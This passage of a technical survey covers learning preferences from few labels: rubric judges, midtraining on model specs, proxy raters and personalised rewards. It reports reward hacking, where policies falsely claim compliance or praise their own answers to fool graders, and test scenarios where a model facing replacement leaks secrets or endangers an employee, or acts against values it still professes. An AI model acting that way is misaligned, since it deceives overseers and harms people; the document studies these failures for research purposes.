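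The rubric's own contribution is better measured against the same judge without a rubric, and that gain is 2.8 points. The rest of the judge's accuracy came from its pretraining. When Xie and colleagues gave the same rubric to a weaker judge, Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on the RewardBench2 benchmark rose only from 43.8% to 45.4%, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 74.4% to 80.9%.

The 70 choices may not have needed to come from humans either, since a rubric made from pairs that GPT-4 had scored was only 0.2 points worse.

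The rubric was also useful for training. Xie and colleagues had the judge label pairs of answers and used the labels to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, this model won 54.2% of comparisons, against 55.1% for a model trained on Skywork's labels. After a correction for length and formatting, its win rate was 57.0%, against 50.3% for the Skywork-trained model. The rubric's criteria about clarity and conciseness probably contributed to this lead.

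### Do preferences rest on a few criteria?

Xie and colleagues argue that a few pairs are enough because people judge answers by a small set of criteria, which the remaining 98.5% of the data only repeats. Some of their evidence supports this. When they ran the whole procedure five times, each on a different sample of pairs, accuracy on each benchmark varied by less than half a point.

The point at which the procedure stopped is much weaker evidence, because the coding rate levels off whatever the data look like. Suppose the criteria had nothing in common, so that their embeddings were all at right angles, and each embedding had length 1. The coding rate of $k$ criteria would then be $\frac{k}{2}\log(1 + 4/k)$, which never exceeds 2. The 43rd criterion would add less than 0.002, the threshold Xie and colleagues used. In their experiment the gain became negative in the sixth batch, so the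 criteria did overlap. But the coding rate measures only how similar the criteria are in meaning, not whether more pairs would have made the judge more accurate.

Choosing varied criteria helped. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, accuracy on RewardBench2 was 75.6% without a rubric, 79.1% with a random selection of the proposed criteria and 82.3% with the varied selection. The random selection produced about half of the gain, presumably because most of the proposals were sensible general advice.

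The five headings are also so broad that the judge has to work out most of what they require. For example, judging the "factual accuracy" of an answer about finance takes knowledge of finance. One of the expert criteria in Rezaei and colleagues' work is that the answer "States shocking basis causes nonlinear effects in margin calls". A judge who didn't already know this couldn't derive it from the word "accuracy".

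Rezaei and colleagues compared general and specific criteria by adding each to the human-written rubrics. A fixed set of general requirements raised the score on expert problems from 39.2 to 39.7, while new criteria tailored to each prompt raised it to 41.5. It therefore seems that people share a few general standards that a strong judge can apply with little help. Far more details make an answer good in a specialist subject, and 70 comparisons from ordinary conversations can't cover them.

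### Rubrics that mislead the judge

Even if the general standards are already in the model, having the judge write its own rubrics may not make it much more accurate. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested this with two judges that they had trained on 5,000 comparisons. With self-written rubrics, average accuracy across four benchmarks fell from 55.0% to 52.8% for the weaker judge, based on Tulu3-8B, and rose from 74.7% to 75.6% for the stronger one, based on Qwen3-8B.

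To find out why, they took 300 difficult pairs, generated five rubrics for each, and had GPT-5 rate the rubrics.

| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Bad rubrics lowered performance about as much as good ones raised it. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly by how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so a rubric counts as "good" to some extent because it happens to favour the right answer. The gains in the table are therefore larger than anyone could expect without already knowing the label.

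Kawabata and Sugawara's remedy uses comparisons to teach the model which rubrics help. For each labelled pair, the model writes 16 rubrics, and the method measures a judge's confidence in the correct answer with and without each one. The rubric that helps most and the one that misleads most become a pair of training examples. A rubric writer learns to produce helpful rubrics, and the judge learns to recognise and ignore misleading ones. Average accuracy rose to 58.3% for Tulu3-8B and 78.5% for Qwen3-8B. When 90% of the supplied rubrics were bad, the trained Qwen3-8B judge got 70% right, compared with 52% for a judge that relied on every rubric.

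*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also trains both a rubric writer and a judge. A language model compares preferred and rejected answers and writes two kinds of criteria. "Hard rules" are explicit requirements in the prompt, such as a word limit, and "principles" are general qualities, such as sound reasoning. Liu and colleagues keep a rubric only if the model reaches the human verdict when using it. They then train the writer to produce similar rubrics from the prompt alone. Averaged over ten tests, the trained pair of 8-billion-parameter models scored 70.1%, while a Qwen3-8B without this training scored 57.7% when it wrote and applied its own rubrics.

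These methods extract more from existing comparisons, but they still need thousands of labelled pairs. A hospital with only 200 comparisons could use a rubric writer that someone else had trained on public data, though its doctors would have to check that the rubrics made sense for medicine.

### Faults that appear during training

Someone who writes a rubric before training has to guess how the model will go wrong. People tend to list what a good answer contains and leave out faults they haven't seen yet. For example, Rezaei and colleagues describe models that learn to praise their own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant". Graders often believe this claim, so it raises the answer's score under a rubric that only asks for relevant advice.

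They also derive a bound on the harm from missing criteria. Suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains some of them with the right weights. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which the true reward would change the policy's parameters, and $g_R$ the direction that the rubric gives. Then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\big]}\; \|w_I\|_1$$

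The first factor measures how sensitive the policy's log-probabilities are to its parameters, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 4, adding one of them with a weight of 3 to the rubric lowers the bound by three quarters. The bound assumes that the grader makes no mistakes. It also covers only one training step, whereas a model can exploit a missing criterion over thousands of steps.

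Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria during training. At each step, it pairs eight of the current policy's answers to a prompt with eight from an earlier policy. A language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. PBRR, the method for repairing reward formulas, also compares current and reference behaviour to find loopholes, but it has a person decide which run is better. In OnlineRubrics, the language model that writes the criteria makes that decision, so the method needs no further human labels.

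The trained model won 46.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval with human-written rubrics alone and 55.0% with OnlineRubrics. Much of the improvement came from longer answers. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, the figures were 28.0% and 30.4%, compared with 28.2% before any training. The gains on other benchmarks were modest but more convincing, including a rise from 36.2% to 38.1% on GPQA-Diamond.

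Liu and Wang found a similar fault when they trained policies with several rubric-based reward models (*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, October 2026). Rubric-ARM-8B, which compares answers in pairs, had predicted preferences more accurately than the OpenRubrics model of the same size (66.3% against 63.9%), but it produced the worst policy under reinforcement learning. After training, that policy followed every checkable instruction, such as a word limit, on 63.4% of prompts, down from 72.1%. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 52.9% to 62.0%, although the gain was much smaller after a correction for style.

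The policy had learned to end responses by explicitly claiming that it had complied with the instructions. It did this in 56 of 541 responses, while the original model did it once. The same reward model improved the policy when used with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of pairs. Reinforcement learning gives a policy many more chances to find claims that the grader will accept.

Liu and Wang's own system, ReVeR, writes its criteria from the prompt alone, before anyone has seen an answer. Its judge can run short programs to check mechanical requirements, so it counts words instead of trusting a claim about them. The score gives priority to hard rules:

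$$S = h + \frac{\bar{s}}{101}$$

Here $h$ is the number of hard rules the answer keeps, and $\bar{s}$ is its average score on the principles, from 0 to 100. The second term is always below 1, so a high score on the principles cannot make up for breaking a rule. Policies trained with this score followed instructions better than the original model and almost never claimed to comply.

In a further experiment, Liu and Wang trained ReVeR's rubric writer with a reward for predicting preferences. Its average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but its rubrics became less like expert-written ones. On prompts with detailed instructions, a combined measure of agreement with the experts' criteria fell from 46.3 to 38.1. Generic principles such as accuracy replaced specific requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish, because two answers that meet all the same requirements can still differ in how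 well they satisfy a principle. The final policies were slightly better under reinforcement learning and slightly worse under DPO. A team that wants to keep the experts' criteria therefore has to check the rubrics as well as the benchmark scores.

### Explaining values before fine-tuning

A rubric affects training through the grader, and the model being trained may never read it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) instead teach the model the explanation itself. They start from a "Model Spec", a document in which a developer describes how the model should behave and why. A language model writes many documents that discuss the spec, and the model being trained learns to predict their text, as in pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning begins after this step.

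In the simplest demonstration, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained only on the documents showed the same values less strongly, so both the documents and the conversations contributed.

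Bayes' rule shows why an explanation can have this effect. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that the assistant values affordability, $B$ the hypothesis that it values American things, and $D$ the cheese conversations:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Both hypotheses predict the same choices of cheese, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds after fine-tuning equal the odds before it. The explanation therefore determines the outcome. The two models behaved roughly as this calculation would suggest, although a neural network doesn't carry it out explicitly.

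The same equation shows how a wrong explanation would mislead the assistant. Suppose doctors write example answers that always recommend older generic drugs because decades of use have revealed their side effects. A developer assumes the doctors want to save patients money and gives that reason in the documents. Every example fits both reasons. When a cheap but barely studied drug comes out, the assistant recommends it. The developer would have had no warning, since the assistant reproduced all the doctors' examples correctly.

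More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because the ratio stays at 1 however many there are. This is worse than the misplaced Gaussian prior, whose harm faded as labels accumulated. To correct the explanation, the doctors would have to provide cases where the two reasons give different answers, such as a drug that is old but expensive.

### How much fine-tuning data an explanation saves

Li and colleagues also tested the method on more serious scenarios, in which a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. The model could prevent this by leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. The spec explained, among other things, how fear of termination can distort judgment. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations that didn't resemble these scenarios.

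Together, the documents and the fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

They then varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach the same result. Qwen3-32B needed about a sixtieth as many, or a tenth if the examples included written reasoning. With written reasoning and the largest numbers of examples, Qwen3-32B did equally well with or without the documents. Both versions took almost no harmful actions by then, so the test could no longer distinguish them. Each setting was trained only once.

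These examples are demonstrations (complete answers for the model to imitate) and, like LIMA's examples, they contain far more information than comparisons do. The experiment therefore doesn't show that documents would reduce the number of comparisons needed by a factor of 10 to 60, or by any particular amount.

The method also needs a lot of text. The documents contain 41 million tokens, about 55 times as much as LIMA's thousand examples. If demonstrations are 500 tokens long, 80,000 of them contain about the same amount, so the method mostly replaces one kind of text with another. A language model can write the documents cheaply, but they are hard to check, because one person reading 250 words a minute would take about 2,000 hours to read them all. Specialists can read the spec itself, but would have to spot-check the documents.

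### Rules compared with explained values

Developers disagree about whether a spec should consist mainly of rules or of explanations. Unexplained rules may not cover a new situation, while broad values may be too vague to settle it. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third instead added enough detailed subrules to match the second's length. All three used the same amount of training data.

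Adding subrules and adding reasons both reduced harmful actions. Reasons were more effective against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. In Qwen3-32B, it was 6%, 2% and 0%. These results cover only one set of rules and one family of models, but they suggest that a doctor who writes "advise urgent care for chest pain" should add a sentence explaining why.

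### How long the effect lasts

Later training can erase what a model learned from documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from documents about values disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction-tuning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a larger experiment with 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AI systems that behave well. The effect appeared on questions close to those stories, but mostly vanished on more realistic tests and after reasoning training. The texts depicted good behaviour in particular scenarios and didn't explain a spec, so this result doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues.

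*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations more directly in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading ships. Some models read 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules for choosing crews, and others read about maximising profit. All of them then learned from 8,192 demonstrations in which fairness and profit led to the same choice. On new cases where the two conflicted, the models that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and those that had read about profit chose profit 92% of the time. These results are broadly consistent with the cheese experiment.

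The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with cases in which profit took priority over the charter. After this change, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Bayes' rule makes such a large effect less surprising. The ambiguous demonstrations don't change the odds, but if a learner expects 5% of demonstrations to contain mistakes, each conflicting one changes the odds by a factor of 19, so eight are enough to outweigh a prior of a billion to one.

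This is encouraging for the hospital with the wrong explanation, since a few well-chosen cases might correct it. But a correct explanation is just as easy to lose. Human raters make mistakes far more often than 2% of the time, although their mistakes don't all point in the same direction. When Baines and colleagues included equal numbers of examples for each motive, both the charter and the profit motive still weakened.

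Documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations of each rule. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the demonstrations. The 110-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time if it had been given documents about the charter and 19% if it hadn't. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The improvement was smaller when the documents described the two clauses without worked examples.

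Asking a model about its values may not reveal that it has stopped acting on them. The model that had switched to pursuing profit could still recall the charter's clauses, and in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed the charter.

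## Learning from less expert raters and from other users

The priors so far came from a pretrained model or from something a specialist wrote. Some teams also have plenty of comparisons from people other than those whose preferences matter, such as less expert raters or other users. These comparisons can replace many of the missing labels if the two groups have enough in common.

### Student doctors and an experienced doctor

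In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025) work out when comparisons from less expert raters reduce the number needed from an expert. In their example, an AI medical assistant learns from many student doctors and one experienced doctor. Two patients in their twenties, both university students, report a morning headache. The student doctor treats the two cases alike, blaming stress and prescribing painkillers. The experienced doctor also treats them alike, but orders a blood test because a headache after lying down could be serious.

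If the team pools all the labels, the model learns to answer like a student doctor, because student doctors supplied most of the data. More of their labels would only make the model imitate them more closely. But student doctors already know which patients belong together, so the model can learn that from their labels, and the expert shouldn't have to teach it.

Zhu and colleagues prove that labels from less expert raters help under four conditions. Let $\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ be the probabilities of all possible answers to prompt $x$ under the policy that the student doctors' preferences imply, and $\pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x)$ the same for the expert.

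| Condition | In symbols | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same groups | $\pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x_1) = \pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x_2)$ exactly when $\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x_1) = \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x_2)$ | Students and expert treat the same patients alike |
| 2. Answers within reach | $\pi^\dagger(\mathcal{X}) \subseteq \tilde\pi(\mathcal{X})$ | Whatever the expert advises for one patient, students advise for some patient |
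| 3. Few dimensions | $\tilde\pi(\mathcal{X}) \subseteq \phi(\mathcal{V})$, with $\mathcal{V} \subset \mathbb{R}^D$ | $D$ numbers are enough to fix the advice |
| 4. Bounded differences | $d(\pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x_1), \pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x_2)) \le L\, d(\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x_1), \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x_2))$ | If students advise two patients similarly, the expert's advice doesn't differ wildly |

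Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all prompts, and $\pi(\mathcal{X})$ is the set of answer distributions that a policy $\pi$ gives for those prompts. The decoder $\phi$ maps each point in the bounded region $\mathcal{V}$ to a probability distribution over answers, and it stretches or shrinks distances only within fixed limits. The distance $d$ between two distributions is proportional to the largest difference between their log-probabilities for the same answer, and $L$ is a constant.

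### Why a small adapter is enough

Suppose advice about headaches depends on a single number, an urgency from 0 (rest at home) to 1 (go to hospital now), so $D = 1$. The argument then has four steps.

1. By the third condition, the student doctors' policy splits into an encoder $\tilde\tau$, which gives each prompt an urgency, and the decoder $\phi$, which turns the urgency into advice.
2. By the second condition, the same decoder can produce all of the expert's advice, so each prompt also has an expert urgency.
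3. By the first condition, patients with the same student urgency have the same expert urgency. The expert's number is therefore a function $g$ of the students' number.
4. By the fourth condition, $g$ can't jump, so knowing it at a few points gives a good idea of its value in between.

Leaving out a linear layer that the paper puts between encoder and decoder, the two policies are

$$\tilde\pi = \phi \circ \tilde\tau, \qquad \pi^\dagger = \phi \circ g \circ \tilde\tau$$

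where the function on the right acts first. The developers learn $\tilde\tau$ and $\phi$ by running DPO on the students' comparisons. They then freeze both and run DPO on the expert's comparisons to learn only the adapter $g$.

If the expert's urgency changes at most three times as fast as the students', and the hospital accepts an error of 0.15, the hospital can divide the scale into ten equal intervals and learn $g$ at the middle of each. No patient is then more than 0.05 from a known point, so the error is at most 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. The expert has to judge only ten kinds of case, however many ways patients describe a headache. But if the advice depended on three numbers, ten intervals for each would give 1,000 kinds of case, and ten numbers would give ten billion.

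The theorem has the same exponential form. To keep the gap between the loss on the expert's labels and the loss on new cases below $\varepsilon$, a sufficient number of expert labels is of order

$$\frac{D}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{C\sqrt{D}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{D}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor, with $C$ standing for the constants. Without the students' data, $D'$, the dimension of a general-purpose embedding of the prompts, replaces $D$, and it is usually far larger. With $D = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the problem's own constants set to 1, the formula gives about 660,000 expert labels. For a ten-dimensional embedding without student data, it gives more than $10^{35}$.

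These numbers aren't suitable for planning a budget. Both are worst-case upper bounds, so the gap between them doesn't prove that learning without students is that much harder. The theorem also assumes that the first stage recovered the encoder and decoder perfectly.

The 2024 version of the paper contains no experiments. For their ICML presentation, Zhu and colleagues added an artificial example with three possible answers, in which the students' log-probabilities are the expert's divided by 5. The students rank the answers correctly but with less confidence. Where the expert's odds are 32 to 1, theirs are 2 to 1. An adapter only has to learn to multiply their log-probabilities by 5. Even in this example, the second condition holds only because some prompts are so clear that the students become as confident as the expert ever is. If the expert's odds never exceeded 32 to 1, the students'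 would never exceed 2 to 1, and the expert's more confident answers would lie outside their range.

### When a condition fails

Crowd workers with no medical training might rate a morning headache and an evening one as equally urgent. The encoder would then give both the same urgency score, and the adapter, whose only input is that score, would have to give both the same output. No number of expert labels could change this while the encoder stays frozen.

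The second condition fails if the less expert raters never choose some kinds of answer that experts would. If student doctors never chose an answer that orders a blood test, for example, the decoder would have no setting that produces one. Student doctors may instead order blood tests for the wrong patients, and the adapter can redirect that advice to the right ones. This makes the condition easier to meet than good coverage, which requires the model to produce the right answer for the right prompt.

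If the third condition fails, the adapter needs so many inputs that training it may take as many labels as learning from scratch. If the fourth fails, two patients can look nearly identical to the students but get opposite advice from the expert, perhaps because one has an allergy. The adapter then needs expert labels near every such boundary. Zhu and colleagues don't expect the fourth condition to hold for crowdsourced preferences or for raters who may be adversarial.

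The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the first one requires that students draw no distinctions that the expert ignores, although an adapter could easily learn to treat those patients the same. The conference version omits this requirement and includes the rest of the first condition in the fourth condition's inequality. Student labels that break every condition come with no guarantee, but they might still teach a model some medicine, and fine-tuning the whole model on expert labels could undo errors that a frozen encoder would preserve.

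No one can confirm the conditions from data either, because they cover every possible prompt and require distributions to be exactly equal. But a team can look for violations. It could show the expert 50 pairs of patients whom the student-trained model treats almost identically. If the expert would also treat the two patients in every pair alike, violations probably affect fewer than 6% of such pairs. The team can also fit both the adapter and the full model to the same expert labels. If the full model keeps improving on held-out cases after the adapter has stopped, the frozen parts lack something needed to match the expert.

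A hospital that hasn't collected its data yet can hire cheap raters even if they are wrong about treatment, as long as they notice the details that matter to the expert and know the range of possible advice. The same criteria apply if the hospital uses an AI model instead of students.

### Fitting a new user with a few weights

Other users' comparisons can mislead a model because people differ in taste, rather than in skill. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A model trained with a single reward for all users can give everyone the first answer, which disappoints 49% of people every time, or alternate between the two, which disappoints everyone about half the time. A model that adapts to each user could give everyone the answer they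 prefer.

Their reward for user $h$ is a weighted sum of shared features:

$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{h,k}\, \phi_k(x,y)$$

The features $\phi_k$ might come to represent qualities such as length or formality, though nobody has to name them. The developers train the features and every rater's weights together, using ordinary comparisons labelled with an anonymous rater number. For a new user, they freeze the features and fit only the $d$ weights, which is plain logistic regression. With 32 features, they fit 32 weights, compared with 2,048 in the final layer of the small Llama model described earlier. Unlike the sparse models, this one uses other people's comparisons to learn which combinations of features are useful.

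The shared features need data from many people. In Barreto and colleagues' bound, the error falls with the square root of

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)$$

for $m$ raters who give $n$ labels each. $W$ is how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, and $B$ is how much the average loss varies between people. More labels per person reduce only the first term. With $W = 0.2$ and $B = 0.05$, a budget of 1,000 labels gives 0.00025 if 1,000 people label one pair each, and 0.0027 if 20 people label 50 each. However, this bound describes how well a sample represents the population. To learn a rater's own weights, the developers still need several labels from that rater.

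Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each user as a mixture of $K$ typical users, or prototypes. In one version, every user has an ideal point, and the reward is higher the closer an answer comes to it:

$$a_h = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{h,k}\, p_k, \qquad w_{h,k} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{h,k} = 1$$

The prototypes $p_k$ come from the pooled data, and a new user's labels determine only the weights. For a simplified version, they prove that the extra error for a new user is of order

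$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $N$ is now the number of training users, $m$ the number of labels from each user, and $D$ the dimension of the embeddings. The second term is the attractive one, since a handful of prototypes calls for only a handful of labels. The first doesn't shrink however many questions the new user answers, because it comes from errors in the shared part. With $D = 100$ and $K = 5$, it takes 12,500 training users to bring that term down to 1.

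Another approach trains a network to adapt from examples, without explicit weights. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), Hejna and Sadigh pretrained a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks and adapted it to each new task with a few queries, which cut the feedback needed for simulated robot-arm tasks by a factor of 20. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) adapts rewards and language-model policies with neural processes, networks that learn to turn a small set of examples directly into predictions.

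*FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation), by Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), puts the user's labelled pairs into the language model's prompt. During training, the model sees a few choices by one user and learns to predict that user's next choice, then does the same for many other users. Collecting such data from people would have been slow and costly, so Singh and colleagues had language models invent the users and generate more than a million preferences. To keep each invented user consistent, when a description didn't settle a choice, they picked an answer at random and added the preference that answer implied to the description.

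### Results with simulated users

All three methods adapted to simulated users with ten labels or fewer.

| Method | New users | Labels per new user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Prefer either long or short summaries | 10 | Predicted 91.6% of choices, against 55.4% for ordinary DPO |
| Reward features | 500 users who like or dislike each of 13 text features | 10 | Predicted about 70% of choices |
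| FSPO | Readers of reviews whose tastes lie between those in training | 4 | Won 71.3% of comparisons with the original model |
| FSPO | The same | 8 | Won 73.6%, or 84.6% when the model first wrote a description of the user |

These users are much simpler than people. PAL's users differ in a single bit, whether they like long or short summaries, and they never make mistakes, so one clear comparison could nearly identify them. The users in the reward-feature experiment take 13 bits to describe. At 0.36 bits per label, a person would need to make at least 36 comparisons to convey that much. (Some of the disagreement behind that figure may reflect taste, so a single person's labels could be more informative.)

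The reward-feature experiment shows more convincingly that the gain depended on having learned the features from people who disagreed. As a control, Barreto and colleagues trained a reward model without distinguishing between raters and then refitted its final layer to each new user. This did no better than using the same reward for everyone. Two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, performed at chance when given ten of the user's choices in the prompt.

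Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models as simulated users, with 50 labels for each new user. Human data had shaped those models, so this test was closer to real people's tastes. The researchers' method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but they had first removed every example on which at most two of the eight or ten models disagreed with the rest.

### Results with real people

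Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people, who first labelled some pairs and then compared personalised answers with ordinary ones on new questions. The participants preferred the personalised answers 68% of the time over those from the original model, and 72% of the time over those from a model fine-tuned on the same varied data without preference training.

It isn't clear how much of this was due to personalisation. In a test with 1,500 simulated people, FSPO won 82.6% of comparisons with the original model, but IPO, a relative of DPO that the paper lists as a baseline, won 72.4%. The human study had no such baseline. It would also have helped to show participants answers tailored to somebody else.

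Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran a stricter test on two public datasets of real people's choices. They split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part:

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

After fitting both, they set every $\delta_u$ to zero and measured how much accuracy fell. On 200 users of the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the change was 0.07 percentage points, well within the noise. They found no benefit even among the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. PRISM, a dataset about contested values, has far fewer comparisons per person. There, a user's own weights predicted that user's choices no better than another user's weights did.

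They also fitted the personal part for 60 Community Alignment users left out of training, with 5, 10, 25 or 50 labels each. Adding it never improved accuracy over the shared weights alone, and with five labels it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The shared weights still predicted these users' choices 2.9 points better than the original reward model did.

The method can detect some personal tastes. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, with two groups wanting opposite things, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So either real tastes in these datasets are weaker than the artificial preference, or they take a form that the method can't represent. The second is plausible because the method takes its features from a frozen reward model that never distinguished between raters, and such features also failed in Barreto and colleagues' control.

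The way companies and researchers collect preferences gives the first explanation some support. PAL predicted real people's choices between images slightly better than an earlier model, even with a single prototype, which treats everybody alike. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to raters remove much of the disagreement from the data. When raters all apply the same rubric, their choices don't reveal how their own tastes differ.

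A formatting error inflated the published accuracy of LoRe, a method that also combines shared rewards with personal weights, to about 98% on held-out choices. The released code formatted chosen answers as plain text and rejected answers as programming lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the original reward model.

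### People outside the shared features

A blind user with a screen reader may care a lot about whether an answer contains a table. If almost none of the training raters did, the shared features may not represent tables at all. The weights fitted for this user will then rely on features that correlate with tables, such as length, and the assistant may be fitted to a preference for short answers instead of a dislike of tables.

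More labels can't repair this. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variation in a user's reward that the features miss. If reward gaps are normally distributed, the best possible weights predict the user's true preference with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{1-\rho}}{180^\circ}$$

This is 90% when the features miss a tenth of the variation, 75% when they miss half, and 60% when they miss nine tenths.

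PAL can also fail when the right feature exists, because its weights can't be negative. If one prototype likes answers of 200 words and the other likes 400, every new user's ideal must lie between the two. For someone who wants 50 words, the nearest ideal is 200, so PAL would choose an answer of 250 words over one of 100. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL won't generalise to people outside the range of its prototypes, and suggest adding new prototypes as such users arrive. Allowing negative weights solves part of the problem. Eldagla and colleagues simulated users who wanted opposite things, with one shared feature. LoRe, which forbids negative weights, scored 51%, while their own method scored 89%.

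Methods that pull everyone towards the average also hurt users with unusual tastes. The population acts as a Gaussian prior whose variance is the spread of tastes between people. With the earlier figures, that prior is as informative as 16 comparisons for a user one standard deviation from the average. For a user three standard deviations away, ten labels with the prior are only about as informative as four without it.

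There is little direct evidence on people with unusual tastes, since none of these experiments recruited them specifically. With eight labels, FSPO's win rate was 80.4% for the kinds of user it had trained on and 73.6% for the new kinds in the table, whose tastes still lay between those of the kinds it had trained on. Eldagla and colleagues found that shared weights from PRISM predicted choices in Community Alignment less well than the original reward model did, so the preferences one population shares may not carry over to another.

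A product team can't reliably recognise these users early from a few labels. If the team tests a personal model on ten held-out choices from a user, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, which is too large to detect any realistic gain. With 50 choices, the standard error is still about 7 points. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) represents this uncertainty by inferring a probability distribution for each new user before deriving the weights. *P-GenRM* (2026) instead groups earlier users into prototypes to help with new users who have given little feedback, which should work best for people who resemble one of the groups.

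If a user's choices stay unpredictable after many labels, the model needs a new feature. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) does this for robots by learning additional nonlinear features from a person's comparisons when the hand-coded ones are too crude to capture, say, an individual driving style. For the screen-reader user, asking what is wrong with the answers and adding a feature that detects tables would be quicker. Barreto and colleagues note that their model should accept hand-written features like this, and each one adds only one weight to fit.

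## AI judgments in place of human labels

A hospital that can't afford many labels from doctors can have a language model predict which answers the doctors would choose. At two cents each, about 10,000 AI judgments cost as much as ten comparisons by doctors. The AI judgments' value depends on how much of their error is systematic rather than random.

Suppose the hospital wants to know how often doctors prefer the new version of its assistant to the old one. The true share is 60%, but the judge picks the new version 70% of the time because its answers are longer. If the hospital averages $N$ AI judgments, the expected squared error is

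$$0.10^2 + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{N}$$

The second term is noise, and going from 100 judgments to 10,000 cuts the standard error from 4.6 percentage points to 0.46. The first term is bias, which stays the same, so with more judgments the hospital's estimate settles on a wrong number. An average of $n$ doctors' labels has an expected squared error of $0.24/n$, which falls to the AI's squared bias of $0.10^2$ at $n = 24$. The average of an unlimited number of these AI judgments is therefore only as accurate as the average of 24 doctors' labels. With a bias of 5 points it would be as accurate as 96 labels, and with a bias of 2 points, 600.

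### How many people a model is worth

The hospital doesn't know the bias, but it can estimate it from questions that people have already answered. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, do this for surveys in which a language model simulates respondents with given traits, such as age and politics. For each old question, they take the first $k$ simulated answers and draw a confidence interval around their average. When $k$ is small, the intervals are wide and usually contain the human average, but as $k$ grows they narrow around the model's average and miss the human one. In one illustration, 40% of people would say yes but 60% of simulated respondents do, and the interval misses the 40% once $k$ reaches about 18.

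The method picks the largest $k$ at which the intervals still miss on only a small share of the old questions. The intervals are $\sqrt{C}$ times as wide as usual, so the model is worth $k/C$ people. One can picture the model as a group of that many real people, one of whom answers each time. This number is roughly inversely proportional to the squared gap between simulated and human averages, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

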